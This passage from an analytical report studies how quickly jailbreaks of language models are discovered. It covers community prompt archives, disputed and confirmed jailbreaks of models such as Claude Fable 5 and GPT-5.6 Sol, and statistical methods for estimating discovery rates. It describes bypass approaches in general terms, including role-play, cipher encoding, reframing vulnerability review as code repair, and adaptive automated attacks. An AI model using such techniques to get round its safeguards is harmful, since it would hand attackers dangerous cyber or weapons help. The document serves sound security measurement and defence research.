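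Over the same period, the name GPT-4 continued to refer to the June 2023 version. Attack success rates on it barely changed, apart from small declines for two attacks, which Chu and colleagues suspect came from minor unannounced changes. Even so, this is the most direct evidence in the archives that attacks on a frozen system only accumulate. The same researchers ran the same tests on both models, and old attacks stopped working only on the one that changed.

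Together, the two studies also show that a fix can take months to reach some developers. The version of GPT-3.5 that blocked most community prompts was available from 6 November 2023, but developers who requested GPT-3.5 without specifying a version continued to receive the June version for another 102 days. The old prompts presumably still worked on that version. How long a jailbreak works can therefore depend as much on when users move to a new version as on when the model's developer finds a fix.

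### Archives from 2025 and 2026

Later community data are more limited. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi et al., 2025) describes a system that monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums from January to May 2025. It collected 352 candidates, of which 198 remained after filtering out unreadable files and near-duplicates. Discord supplied 43% of them, Reddit 31%, GitHub 18% and security forums 8%.

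The researchers modified each prompt in 71 ways and sent the results to nine commercial models. Only 2% of the attempts produced clearly harmful content, with rates from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures aren't comparable to the 69% that community prompts achieved on GPT-3.5 in March 2023, because many of the modifications may have broken prompts that worked in their original form, and another 45% of the replies were ambiguous.

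*PrompTrend* is close to unusable as a measure of pace. It provides only a single snapshot, because Gasmi and colleagues had not yet carried out their plan to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Some of the counts also conflict. In one passage, the daily stream of posts yields 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, but the total for the whole five months is given as 198. The 198 figure is firmer and works out to about 40 a month, but it mixes attacks on many models and includes prompts that may never have worked on any of them.

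*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from December 2022 to November 2025. It placed jailbreaking in a broad group of topics about basic use and adoption, and that group's share of the forum shrank over time. Talk of jailbreaks may have declined with the rest of the group, which would hint at falling public interest but would not show that jailbreaking had become rarer or harder. Dai and colleagues stress that people post what they find worth posting, which is usually what is new or upsetting. Posts about programming also became less common, though people presumably did not stop using ChatGPT to program. Enthusiasts may also have moved to specialised forums, including one devoted to jailbreaks that had gained over 12,000 members in its first six months.

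### Who and what the archives miss

Very few people who jailbreak a chatbot ever post about it. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed users and found 228 who had tried, about a quarter of the chatbot users in the sample, judging by its percentages. They wanted to test limits, amuse themselves or get information the chatbot had refused. When Shen and colleagues studied the main ChatGPT forum, it had 2.3 million members, but the jailbreak prompts they collected from it came from 147 accounts. That gap is enormous, although their method missed some prompts because it picked up only posts with the right tag and a standard layout.

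Logs of real conversations include people who never post in jailbreak communities. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined collections totalling more than two million conversations, but only WildChat covered enough time to show a trend. Its users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023, when OpenAI updated the models. The researchers conclude that ordinary users do not get past a certain level of sophistication and that the jailbreaking arms race is largely a myth.

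Their definition of a successful jailbreak makes that conclusion hard to accept for serious attacks. They counted any conversation in which software rated both the user's words and the reply as toxic, which includes a rude joke but probably excludes a calm, disguised request for weapons information. The finding may well hold for casual users. It also fits poorly with the GPT-3.5 comparison, where community prompts worked almost as well on the June version as on the March one, so toxicity and jailbreak success are evidently different things.

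Duplicates and untested claims inflate the archives' counts. Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 entries marked as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' archive. Removing duplicates left 2,674, and only about 900 of those were universal, by which they meant that a user could attach any harmful question. Many of the rest were long role-plays that only produced sexual content. Users argued in the comments about whether prompts worked, and votes on JailbreakChat were a rough check at best, since voters could be using different versions of ChatGPT.

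The attacks missing from public archives are harder to correct for because they differ in kind from the public ones. Public prompts rely largely on role-play and invented characters. *PrompTrend* found encoding to be the least effective of its eight categories, but 19 of the 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* use ciphers to hide the request and the reply. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers working through Anthropic's bounty or for government institutes, and an archive of forum posts would give a poor idea of what such people can do. Gasmi and colleagues, who collected only public posts in English, suspect that the most serious techniques stay in private or criminal channels.

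Outsiders can see some of the movement into private channels. One family of prompts in Shen and colleagues' archive took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, far longer than the usual lag of about three weeks. Users had asked one another in the comments to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. The researchers could date this family only because they had found an invitation to the Discord server.

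## What happened to deployed models after launch

The community archives are most detailed for 2023. For models released in 2025 and 2026, the public record consists mainly of news reports, developers' accounts, and announcements by people who say they have jailbroken a model. Most of these sources give exact dates, but their descriptions of what happened often conflict.

A jailbreak is claimed when somebody says it works, and confirmed when someone other than the finder reproduces it on the named system and checks that the replies contain help the safeguards were meant to withhold. The developer can usually check this best because it has the logs and can tell which model wrote a reply, but it also has a commercial interest in finding nothing. Confirmation is most convincing when an outside evaluator finds the jailbreak and the developer publishes the finding. A jailbreak can be trivial or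 serious whether or not it has been confirmed.

### Claude Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic says the two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would give the public something close to Mythos 5.

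Within about two days of Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model had been "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes Pliny's screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said were the model's internal instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that none of this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards. Anthropic also argued that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which works on nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers intact.

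Both accounts could be partly right. Talking a model out of its refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, and on subjects the classifiers don't cover, those refusals may be the main safeguard. Anthropic's much stricter definition of a true jailbreak requires meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It is unclear from the published exchange whether any of the screenshots met that definition. The leaked instructions aren't evidence that they did, because Anthropic doesn't try to prevent such leaks and publishes its models' instructions itself.

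The answers from another model may have come from Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in a sensitive area, the system passes it to that older model, which writes the reply. This is a guess, because Anthropic did not tell SecurityWeek which model was responsible, but such a handoff could easily lead a tester to credit a success to the wrong model.

The claim soon circulated as fact. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on the well-known security blog Schneier on Security, stated that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" and did not mention Anthropic's denial. A history based on expert commentary would have recorded a confirmed failure of the cyber safeguards in the first week.

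### The Amazon report and the export-control order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work, according to *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026). It had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use the same approach to locate weaknesses.

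Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also raised it with White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury secretary at the officials' suggestion. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct these calls from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals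 from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 had been available for about three and a half days.

The letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic wrote that evening that it believed the order was based on a report it had reviewed, and by 30 June it was explicitly identifying the report as Amazon's. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, attributes the order to Pliny's viral post instead, but gives no evidence that the post led to it. Hall was writing for 0DIN, a company that pays outsiders to report flaws in AI systems.

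Anthropic's version has better support. Axios and Fortune's reporters both trace the order to Amazon, and the White House adviser David Sacks attributed the finding to a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which fits Amazon much better than an anonymous hacker. But the jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, when officials were already unhappy about which foreign companies had access to the Mythos models.

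Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem. In Sacks's account, as summarised by Fortune (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Anthropic's side describes a sudden deadline with no details of the threat. Ninety minutes would not have been enough to train and test a new classifier, so a demand to fix the model in that time would effectively have been a demand to withdraw it.

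### How serious the Amazon finding was

Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that many less capable ones could find them too, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos 5, and classified the finding as a minor jailbreak, its lowest class.

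Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, did not mention that demonstration. It said the company had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The exploit code appears only in the account of 30 June. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the things Fable 5's classifiers should stop, at least until the company has better ways to ensure that only legitimate users have access. So part of Amazon's finding seems to be something Anthropic wants its classifiers to block, even if the result was available elsewhere.

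Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report and thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask, which is what the model is for. Anthropic had requested the review, so it was not fully independent. But about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter that made similar points. According to Kahn, the letter named several other models that could review code in much the same way.

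Officials took a different view. Sacks called the issue serious but easily resolved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. These arguments mostly concern Anthropic's response and the underlying model's capability. None of the officials quoted disputed that weaker models could find the same flaws.

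OpenAI argues that narrow jailbreaks are less worrying in cybersecurity because serious hacking with an AI model takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and the effort rises rapidly for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each one. By that reasoning, Amazon's technique was of limited use unless it worked on many kinds of task, and nobody has shown publicly that it did.

| Finding on Fable 5 | What the finder reported | Confirmation | Severity |
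|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, before launch | Answers to single hacking questions, and sometimes several steps of a longer task | Yes, published by Anthropic as interim results | Not universal |
| Pliny the Liberator, within about two days | Useful answers on several dangerous subjects | No, Anthropic disputes it | None, according to Anthropic |
| Amazon, by 11 June | A way around the refusal to look for software flaws | Yes, by Anthropic, with a review by Moussouris | Minor according to Anthropic, serious according to Sacks |

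### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

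The 99% figure covers one technique. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or whether they included rewordings, which had made many of the old prompts that OpenAI blocked in GPT-3.5 work again. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts, although account monitoring might end the attack long before that.

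The classifier may also have had little effect on what users can learn. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the user may get much the same answer.

Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier disproves the first prediction, if that prediction is read narrowly. The second seems to have been correct, since Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

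### Eleven old attacks on the first day

0DIN tests each new model against all the jailbreaks it knows of as soon as the model comes out. Hall reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed any of the 11. 0DIN sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, and Hall's article advertises it, so the company has a commercial reason to stress that even strong models can still be jailbroken.

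If the count is right, Fable 5's discovery curve starts at 11, because people had already developed these attacks on earlier models. The attacks probably carry over because successive models are trained on similar data with similar methods, and so respond to some kinds of prompt in similar ways. They raise the curve's starting point but don't show its slope. Plotting them by the date of Hall's article, 16 June, would wrongly show a jump of 11 four days after the model went offline.

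Hall calls 11 a floor because the order cut testing short, but also writes that 0DIN completed its run before access ended. If the run was complete, 11 is the count for the full catalogue, and the increase Hall expects would come from researchers trying new techniques on the model. Those would be new discoveries and would belong on the later part of the curve. If 0DIN had not finished the catalogue, the true number of old attacks that worked may be higher, and the comparison with 130 and 91 is biased against the older models.

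Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so readers cannot work out what share of it failed. Hall also does not say which harmful requests 0DIN used, how many times it tried each attack, or who judged the replies. After the handover to Opus 4.8, on which 91 attacks worked, a tester who read only the reply could mistake some of that model's answers for Fable 5's. A careful test would avoid this error because the system tells users when it switches models, but Hall does not mention it.

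The larger problem is that a catalogue test favours a developer that has studied the catalogue. 0DIN rewards people who disclose their finds responsibly, so the developer usually hears about them and can train its classifiers on those attacks and similar ones. The next model will then do very well on a test of the same attacks, even if a skilled person could invent a new one as quickly as before. The decline from 130 to 11 is good evidence that Anthropic has dealt with old attacks, which matters because most casual users rely on them, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly people discover new ones.

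Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the blocking safeguards turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, it completed 10%. After OpenAI strengthened them, the figure fell to zero.

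GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored perfectly against a catalogue that contained only this attack. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks that the model carried out by itself, including developing exploits, and seemed to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that the institute reported before launch. The institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

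### Time to the first jailbreak

The first confirmed universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore came before its release. The same is true of GPT-5.5, which the institute also broke. According to OpenAI, the institute could not check the final repairs because the version it received had a configuration error. In OpenAI's other tests with outside experts, the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that those experts had found and OpenAI had verified, which again shows that known attacks had stopped working.

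The table gives the available dates for these and other models. Cells marked "Unconfirmed" rely on claims that nobody else has publicly verified.

| Model | Release | First public claim | First confirmed universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new classifiers (public demonstration) | 3 February 2025 | None before the confirmed result | Day 6 or 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | By 23 February (unconfirmed) | None established |
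| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | OpenAI's system card | Before release, on an earlier version of the safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2026 | By 16 June, for attacks said to work at launch (unconfirmed) | None established |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Within about two days (unconfirmed) | None known by day 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Preview 26 June, public launch 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's system card, at launch | Before release, in every round of testing |
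| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Date not established | Found by FAR.AI, days since release not established |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Date not established | None found in 74 hours of expert testing |
| Open-weight models | Various | Dates not established | No jailbreak needed, since users can remove the safeguards |

These times measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. Only the February 2025 demonstration gives the time between opening a system to the public and a universal jailbreak that the developer confirmed, and it was a contest with set questions and cash prizes rather than an ordinary launch. The GPT results come from experts with privileged access. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary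 attackers would have none of this and would presumably need longer. They would also face the repaired version, and none of these sources shows how long that version resisted jailbreaks.

The Opus 4.6 entry is the weakest. Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026) repeats a claim to which, by its own account, Anthropic had not publicly responded. The thirty minutes also seem to be how long the attack took rather than how long after release it occurred, two figures that headlines often confuse.

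Open-weight models don't fit the table well, because people can remove their safeguards on the first day without finding a jailbreak. People still look for jailbreaks in these models, and new jailbreaks matter to anyone who runs an open-weight model as a service with its own filters. But a long wait for the first jailbreak would not show that such a model was safe.

Few confirmed cases date from the second half of 2026. The clearest are the universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, which became public with its launch in July. FAR.AI also broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in its searches. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 since its return. That is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because Anthropic now invites researchers to report jailbreaks privately, so a serious one might never become public.

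The official response to a jailbreak is a poor guide to how serious it was. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security research from disclose.io, calls the summer's GPT-5.6 findings arguably worse than Amazon's from the same season, since they were universal and extended to writing exploits. Yet the US government withdrew Fable 5 over Amazon's finding and cleared GPT-5.6 Sol for general release on 8 July. Officials may have been judging the models more than the jailbreaks. An administration official told Axios in June that other companies' models did not reach the level at which the government saw a national security threat.

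### What the dates leave out

Famous launches attract far more attackers, which alone can shorten the time to the first jailbreak. Suppose each attacker has a 1% chance of success per day. With ten attackers, the first success takes about ten days on average. With 1,000, it almost certainly comes on the first day, even though the model is no weaker and each attacker is no faster. Fable 5 drew Amazon's researchers, 0DIN and Pliny within three days. A little-known model might go months without a reported jailbreak because hardly anyone has tried.

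People also rarely announce failed attempts to jailbreak a model, so a news archive can't be used to calculate how many jailbreaks are found per hour of effort. The archive will miss some successes too, because criminals have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret and a company that finds one may tell only the developer. Amazon's finding became public because its chief executive happened to be on the phone with the White House.

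Fable 5's timeline needs a separate correction because the public could use the model for only about three and a half of the 22 days between its release on 9 June and its return on 1 July. A discovery curve plotted by date would go flat for more than two weeks in June because nobody had access, and this would look like the quiet period in software.

The system that came back also had a new cyber classifier, so a jailbreak that failed in July might have worked on launch day. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, which cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to Opus 4.8 by about 85% in the company's tests. Many questions that the filters had blocked on 6 August were permitted a day later. Getting Fable 5 to answer one of them would have counted as a minor jailbreak in July but not in September.

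## Estimating the discovery rate, with its uncertainty

Bounties are a better starting point than news archives for estimating how many jailbreaks people find per day, because they record how much people searched as well as when they found something. News archives show only when people announced jailbreaks. Multiplying the number of jailbreaks that bounty participants found per hour by the hours that real attackers spend each day gives an estimate of the daily rate. However, the hourly rate rests on a handful of finds, and the attackers' hours are largely guesswork.

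### From hours to days

In the bounty on Anthropic's production-grade classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. If finds are independent and the average rate is constant, the number of finds in a fixed amount of work follows a Poisson distribution. Let μ be the true average number of finds per 1,736 hours. The exact 95% interval for μ, given one find, comes from two equations:

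e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ ≈ 5.6

1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, which gives μ ≈ 0.025

If the true discovery rate were at the upper limit, a trial of this size would produce one find or none only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower limit, the trial would produce at least one find only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a system that people break, on average, anywhere from once every 312 hours to once every 68,600 hours.

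Real attackers might spend 100 skilled hours a day on such a system. At that level of effort, the central estimate is one discovery every 17 days, with a range from three days to nearly two years. Doubling the assumed hours would halve these intervals.

| Skilled hours per day | Central estimate | Fast end | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 174 days | 31 days | 19 years |
| 100 | 17 days | 3 days | 1.9 years |
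| 1,000 | 1.7 days | 7.5 hours | 69 days |

Pooling similar systems narrows the range. The exchange classifier, the two-stage cascade and the production-grade system all judge each reply together with its request, and their rates per query are close enough that they could be the same. Participants found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in them over 993,000 queries, or roughly 9,700 hours if those in the first two trials sent about 100 queries an hour. That is one per 1,200 hours, or one every 12 days at 100 hours a day, with a 95% interval of six to 28 days. This narrower range assumes that the three systems were equally strong and that the changes in questions and prizes made no difference.

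The rate is much lower under a stricter definition that counts only attacks that got answers to all eight questions. Only one of those eight attacks did, which works out to about 97 days per find at 100 hours a day, with an interval from 17 days to ten years.

Both intervals are probably too narrow, because finds are not really independent. Someone who has just broken a classifier knows how to build a second attack on it, and a few participants are far better than the rest. Errors in measuring the hours matter less. In the prototype trial, the 90% interval that Sharma and colleagues gave for total hours ran from 31% below their estimate to 57% above it, whereas the discovery rate is uncertain by nearly sixfold in one direction and fortyfold in the other. They estimated hours from activity in the query logs, so the "100 hours a day" multiplied by the rate also has to mean time spent actively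 querying a model.

### How much time real attackers spend

Participants in the prototype trial together spent about 80 hours a day over two months. In the February 2025 demonstration, people who passed at least one question spent about 530 hours a day, and all participants together spent over 1,400. So 100 hours a day is similar to the effort in a paid programme with invited participants, and 1,000 is similar to the effort in a famous public contest. We don't know whether anyone keeps up such effort for months without prizes.

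Evidence on criminals is thinner. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If each account's owner had spent ten hours trying to get past the safeguards, the total would be about 23 hours a day across all the company's models. The ten hours is a guess, many of these people may not have needed a jailbreak, and the total leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't catch or didn't include. Still, this estimate suggests that the bottom row of the table is too high for ordinary cybercrime against one model.

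The number of malicious users is also a poor guide to the number of people searching for jailbreaks. Google describes underground services such as Xanthorox, whose operators advertise an independent AI model but resell access to jailbroken commercial ones. One working jailbreak can supply all of a service's customers, and their payments could fund someone to search for the next one full-time.

Skill may matter more than total hours. The Star, which reported the UK AI Security Institute's six-hour attack on OpenAI's newest chatbot, also reports that the institute's team attacked another system with a custom algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts until the system supplied a recipe for a lethal mixture. An hour of automated attacks is very different from an hour of typing prompts by hand.

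One success after six hours is weak evidence about the average, since it is compatible with anything from 1.6 to 237 hours per find. But if the average were six hours, and one of the 100 daily hours were this productive, that hour alone would produce a find every six days, while the other 99 would produce one every 17 or 18 days. The comparison mixes different systems, and the institute often has access that outsiders lack. Even so, one exceptional team could change the calendar rate more than doubling the crowd would.

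A rough check on this comes from a longer period. In a review of one year's work, the UK AI Security Institute reports that biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreak paths. If "dozens" means at least 24, the testers found an average of at least two a month. These vulnerabilities varied in severity and came from several systems, so the rate for universal jailbreaks of any one system must have been lower.

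### What a test with no finds can rule out

SecurityWeek reported that the bounty before Fable 5's launch yielded no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If the rate is λ finds per hour, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours is e^(−1,000λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 0.003. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore one universal jailbreak every 334 hours, or one every three or four days if testers together work 100 hours a day.

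When testing finds no jailbreak, the 95% upper limit on the discovery rate is about three divided by the hours of testing, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out low rates therefore takes a lot of testing. Ruling out a rate above one find per 1,736 hours would take about 5,200 hours without a find. If attackers work 100 hours a day, ruling out more than one find a month would take about 9,000 hours. Trajectory Labs spent 74 expert hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with a rate as high as one every 25 hours of similar work.

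Testing can also often find nothing in a system that people can break. At the production-grade system's central rate, 1,000 hours of testing would produce no high-risk vulnerability 56% of the time. Davies reported in December 2025 that the institute had broken every model it had tried, so it would be unreasonable to treat finding nothing as evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also relies on the rule of three. None of its 1,000 random combinations of techniques was universal on either model, so at most about 0.3% of such combinations are likely to be. Timm and colleagues calculated the figure as the average an attacker would spend if the share were at that limit. It is not a minimum, because at that share an attacker would have nearly a 10% chance of succeeding after spending a tenth as much.

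The test also left out methods that repeatedly query the target and adapt to its replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and found that these adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. FAR.AI's zero is therefore weak evidence about the attacks most likely to succeed.

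### Whether better classifiers slowed attackers down

Anthropic's oldest system in the bounty comparison had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the newest had one in 198,000 queries. Chance could explain this apparently large improvement.

The two trials produced 14 finds, and the newer system received 22% of the queries. If both systems were equally strong, each find would have had a 22% chance of coming from the newer system's trial. The probability of no finds in that trial would be 0.78^14, or about 3%, and the probability of exactly one would be 14 × 0.22 × 0.78^13, or about 12%. Two equally strong systems would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the newer one about 15% of the time.

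The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 157 times fewer vulnerabilities per query in the newer system to 1.8 times as many. If the one attacker who succeeded against the newer system had failed, all 13 finds would have been in the old one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, the chance of that would be 0.78^13, or about 4%. The same trial would then have looked like convincing evidence of a difference.

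Comparing all three later systems with the oldest one gives a clearer answer. The later systems had eight finds in 993,000 queries, and the oldest had 13 in 695,000. A gap this large in the later systems' favor would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. That is decent evidence that reading the reply together with the request helped, though the grouping could have been chosen after seeing the results, and Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions partway through. Because each system was a different target, the comparison doesn't show whether discovery slows down on a frozen system.

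### Estimating what nobody has reported

Known attacks give some information about how many are still unknown. If almost every incoming report describes an attack the developer has already seen, there are probably few easily found attacks left. If almost every report describes a new attack, there are probably many more to find.

Alan Turing turned this idea into a formula while breaking Enigma codes, according to the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it further. The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new attack as s/n, where n is the number of reports so far and s is the number of attacks that appear in exactly one of them.

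Imagine that a developer receives 50 valid reports about one frozen system in five months. They describe 25 distinct attacks:

| Times reported | Number of attacks | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 7 | 14 |
| Three times | 4 | 12 |
| Six times | 2 | 12 |

The estimate is 12/50, so the next report has about a 24% chance of describing a new attack. At ten reports a month, the developer should expect two or three new attacks next month, down from an average of five a month so far. In this example, duplicates reveal a slowdown that would be hard to see in the monthly totals.

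The estimate is imprecise with so few reports. *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to automated software testing, cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1 divided by the number of reports. For 50 reports, the typical error is up to 14 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 10% or 38%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using s/n to decide when software is ready for release. The estimate is conservative only on average, although they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of 25 reports on a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 29.3%, compared with an average true value of 27.7%. It was below the true value in 47% of runs, so a developer can't rely on it as a guarantee.

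The estimate also applies only to attackers like those who sent the reports. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits it to attackers with about the same resources as the tester, or fewer. A low s/n among hobbyists would not show that a government team would find few new jailbreaks. If a bounty pays only the first person to report an attack, few people will bother to report it again, and s/n will be too high. If someone posts an attack online and fifty people copy it into their reports, s/n will be too low.

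### Counting the overlap between two teams

Capture-recapture estimates how many attacks exist, not just the chance that the next one will be new. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some frogs, release them, catch a second group and see how many have marks. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed doing the same with software vulnerabilities. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ frogs, and m frogs are in both, the estimated population is n₁n₂/m. Geer recommends a slightly different formula for real samples:

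N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Suppose two teams independently attack the same frozen system. One finds 12 jailbreaks, the other finds 10, and four are the same. The formula gives about 28 jailbreaks in total. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 10 remain. The estimated total would have been 47 with an overlap of two and 19 with an overlap of six. Small chance differences in what the teams try can therefore change the estimate by more than a factor of two.

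The formula assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find, which is certainly false. Both teams will find the easy ones, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. If both teams find only the same eight easy attacks, the formula gives a total of eight, even if a thousand difficult ones exist. Geer passes on advice from earlier work on design flaws to group flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. That requires some overlap within every group, which would take far more finds than any jailbreak trial has produced. Geer also suggests using at least three independent tests of the same target.

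*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects using the method in automated software testing, because it is unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and the two searches are not independent. Both objections also apply to jailbreaks, perhaps more strongly.

Timm and colleagues offer a partial solution to the problem of deciding when two attacks are the same. They measure how similar two jailbreaks are by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either. If one uses techniques A, B and C, and the other uses B, C and D, the similarity is two out of four, or 0.5. Their formula counts two equally effective jailbreaks with that similarity as about 1.3 distinct ones. This avoids having to classify every pair as either the same or different, but it requires a list of techniques, so it works best for attacks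 that researchers assembled from a known set.

Interest in Geer's proposal has returned now that AI systems can search for software flaws cheaply. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* discusses it as a way to estimate how many flaws are still hidden in a company's code. Repeated AI searches could supply the large samples the method needs, but copies of the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimated total too low.

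Developers could publish the data for both methods without revealing any prompts. For each valid report, they would need to give the date, the version of the whole system, a code for the attack, an anonymous code for the finder, and whether the finder had seen the attack elsewhere. They would also need to accept duplicate reports and state their rule for merging similar attacks. To convert the results into rates, they would need to publish total hours and queries, including those of people who found nothing.

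*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) measured how hard a flaw in the Chromium or Firefox browser was to discover by the chance that a second person would find it. The same kind of data on jailbreaks would help with Anthropic's draft severity scale, which already scores jailbreaks on how easily an attacker could obtain them. Assessors now have to judge this largely by opinion.

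### Attackers who wait

Some people who find a jailbreak may save it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, models an attacker who must choose between using a jailbreak now and keeping it for a more capable model. Waiting is risky because the developer may block the attack, but the more capable model can do more for the attacker if the jailbreak still works.

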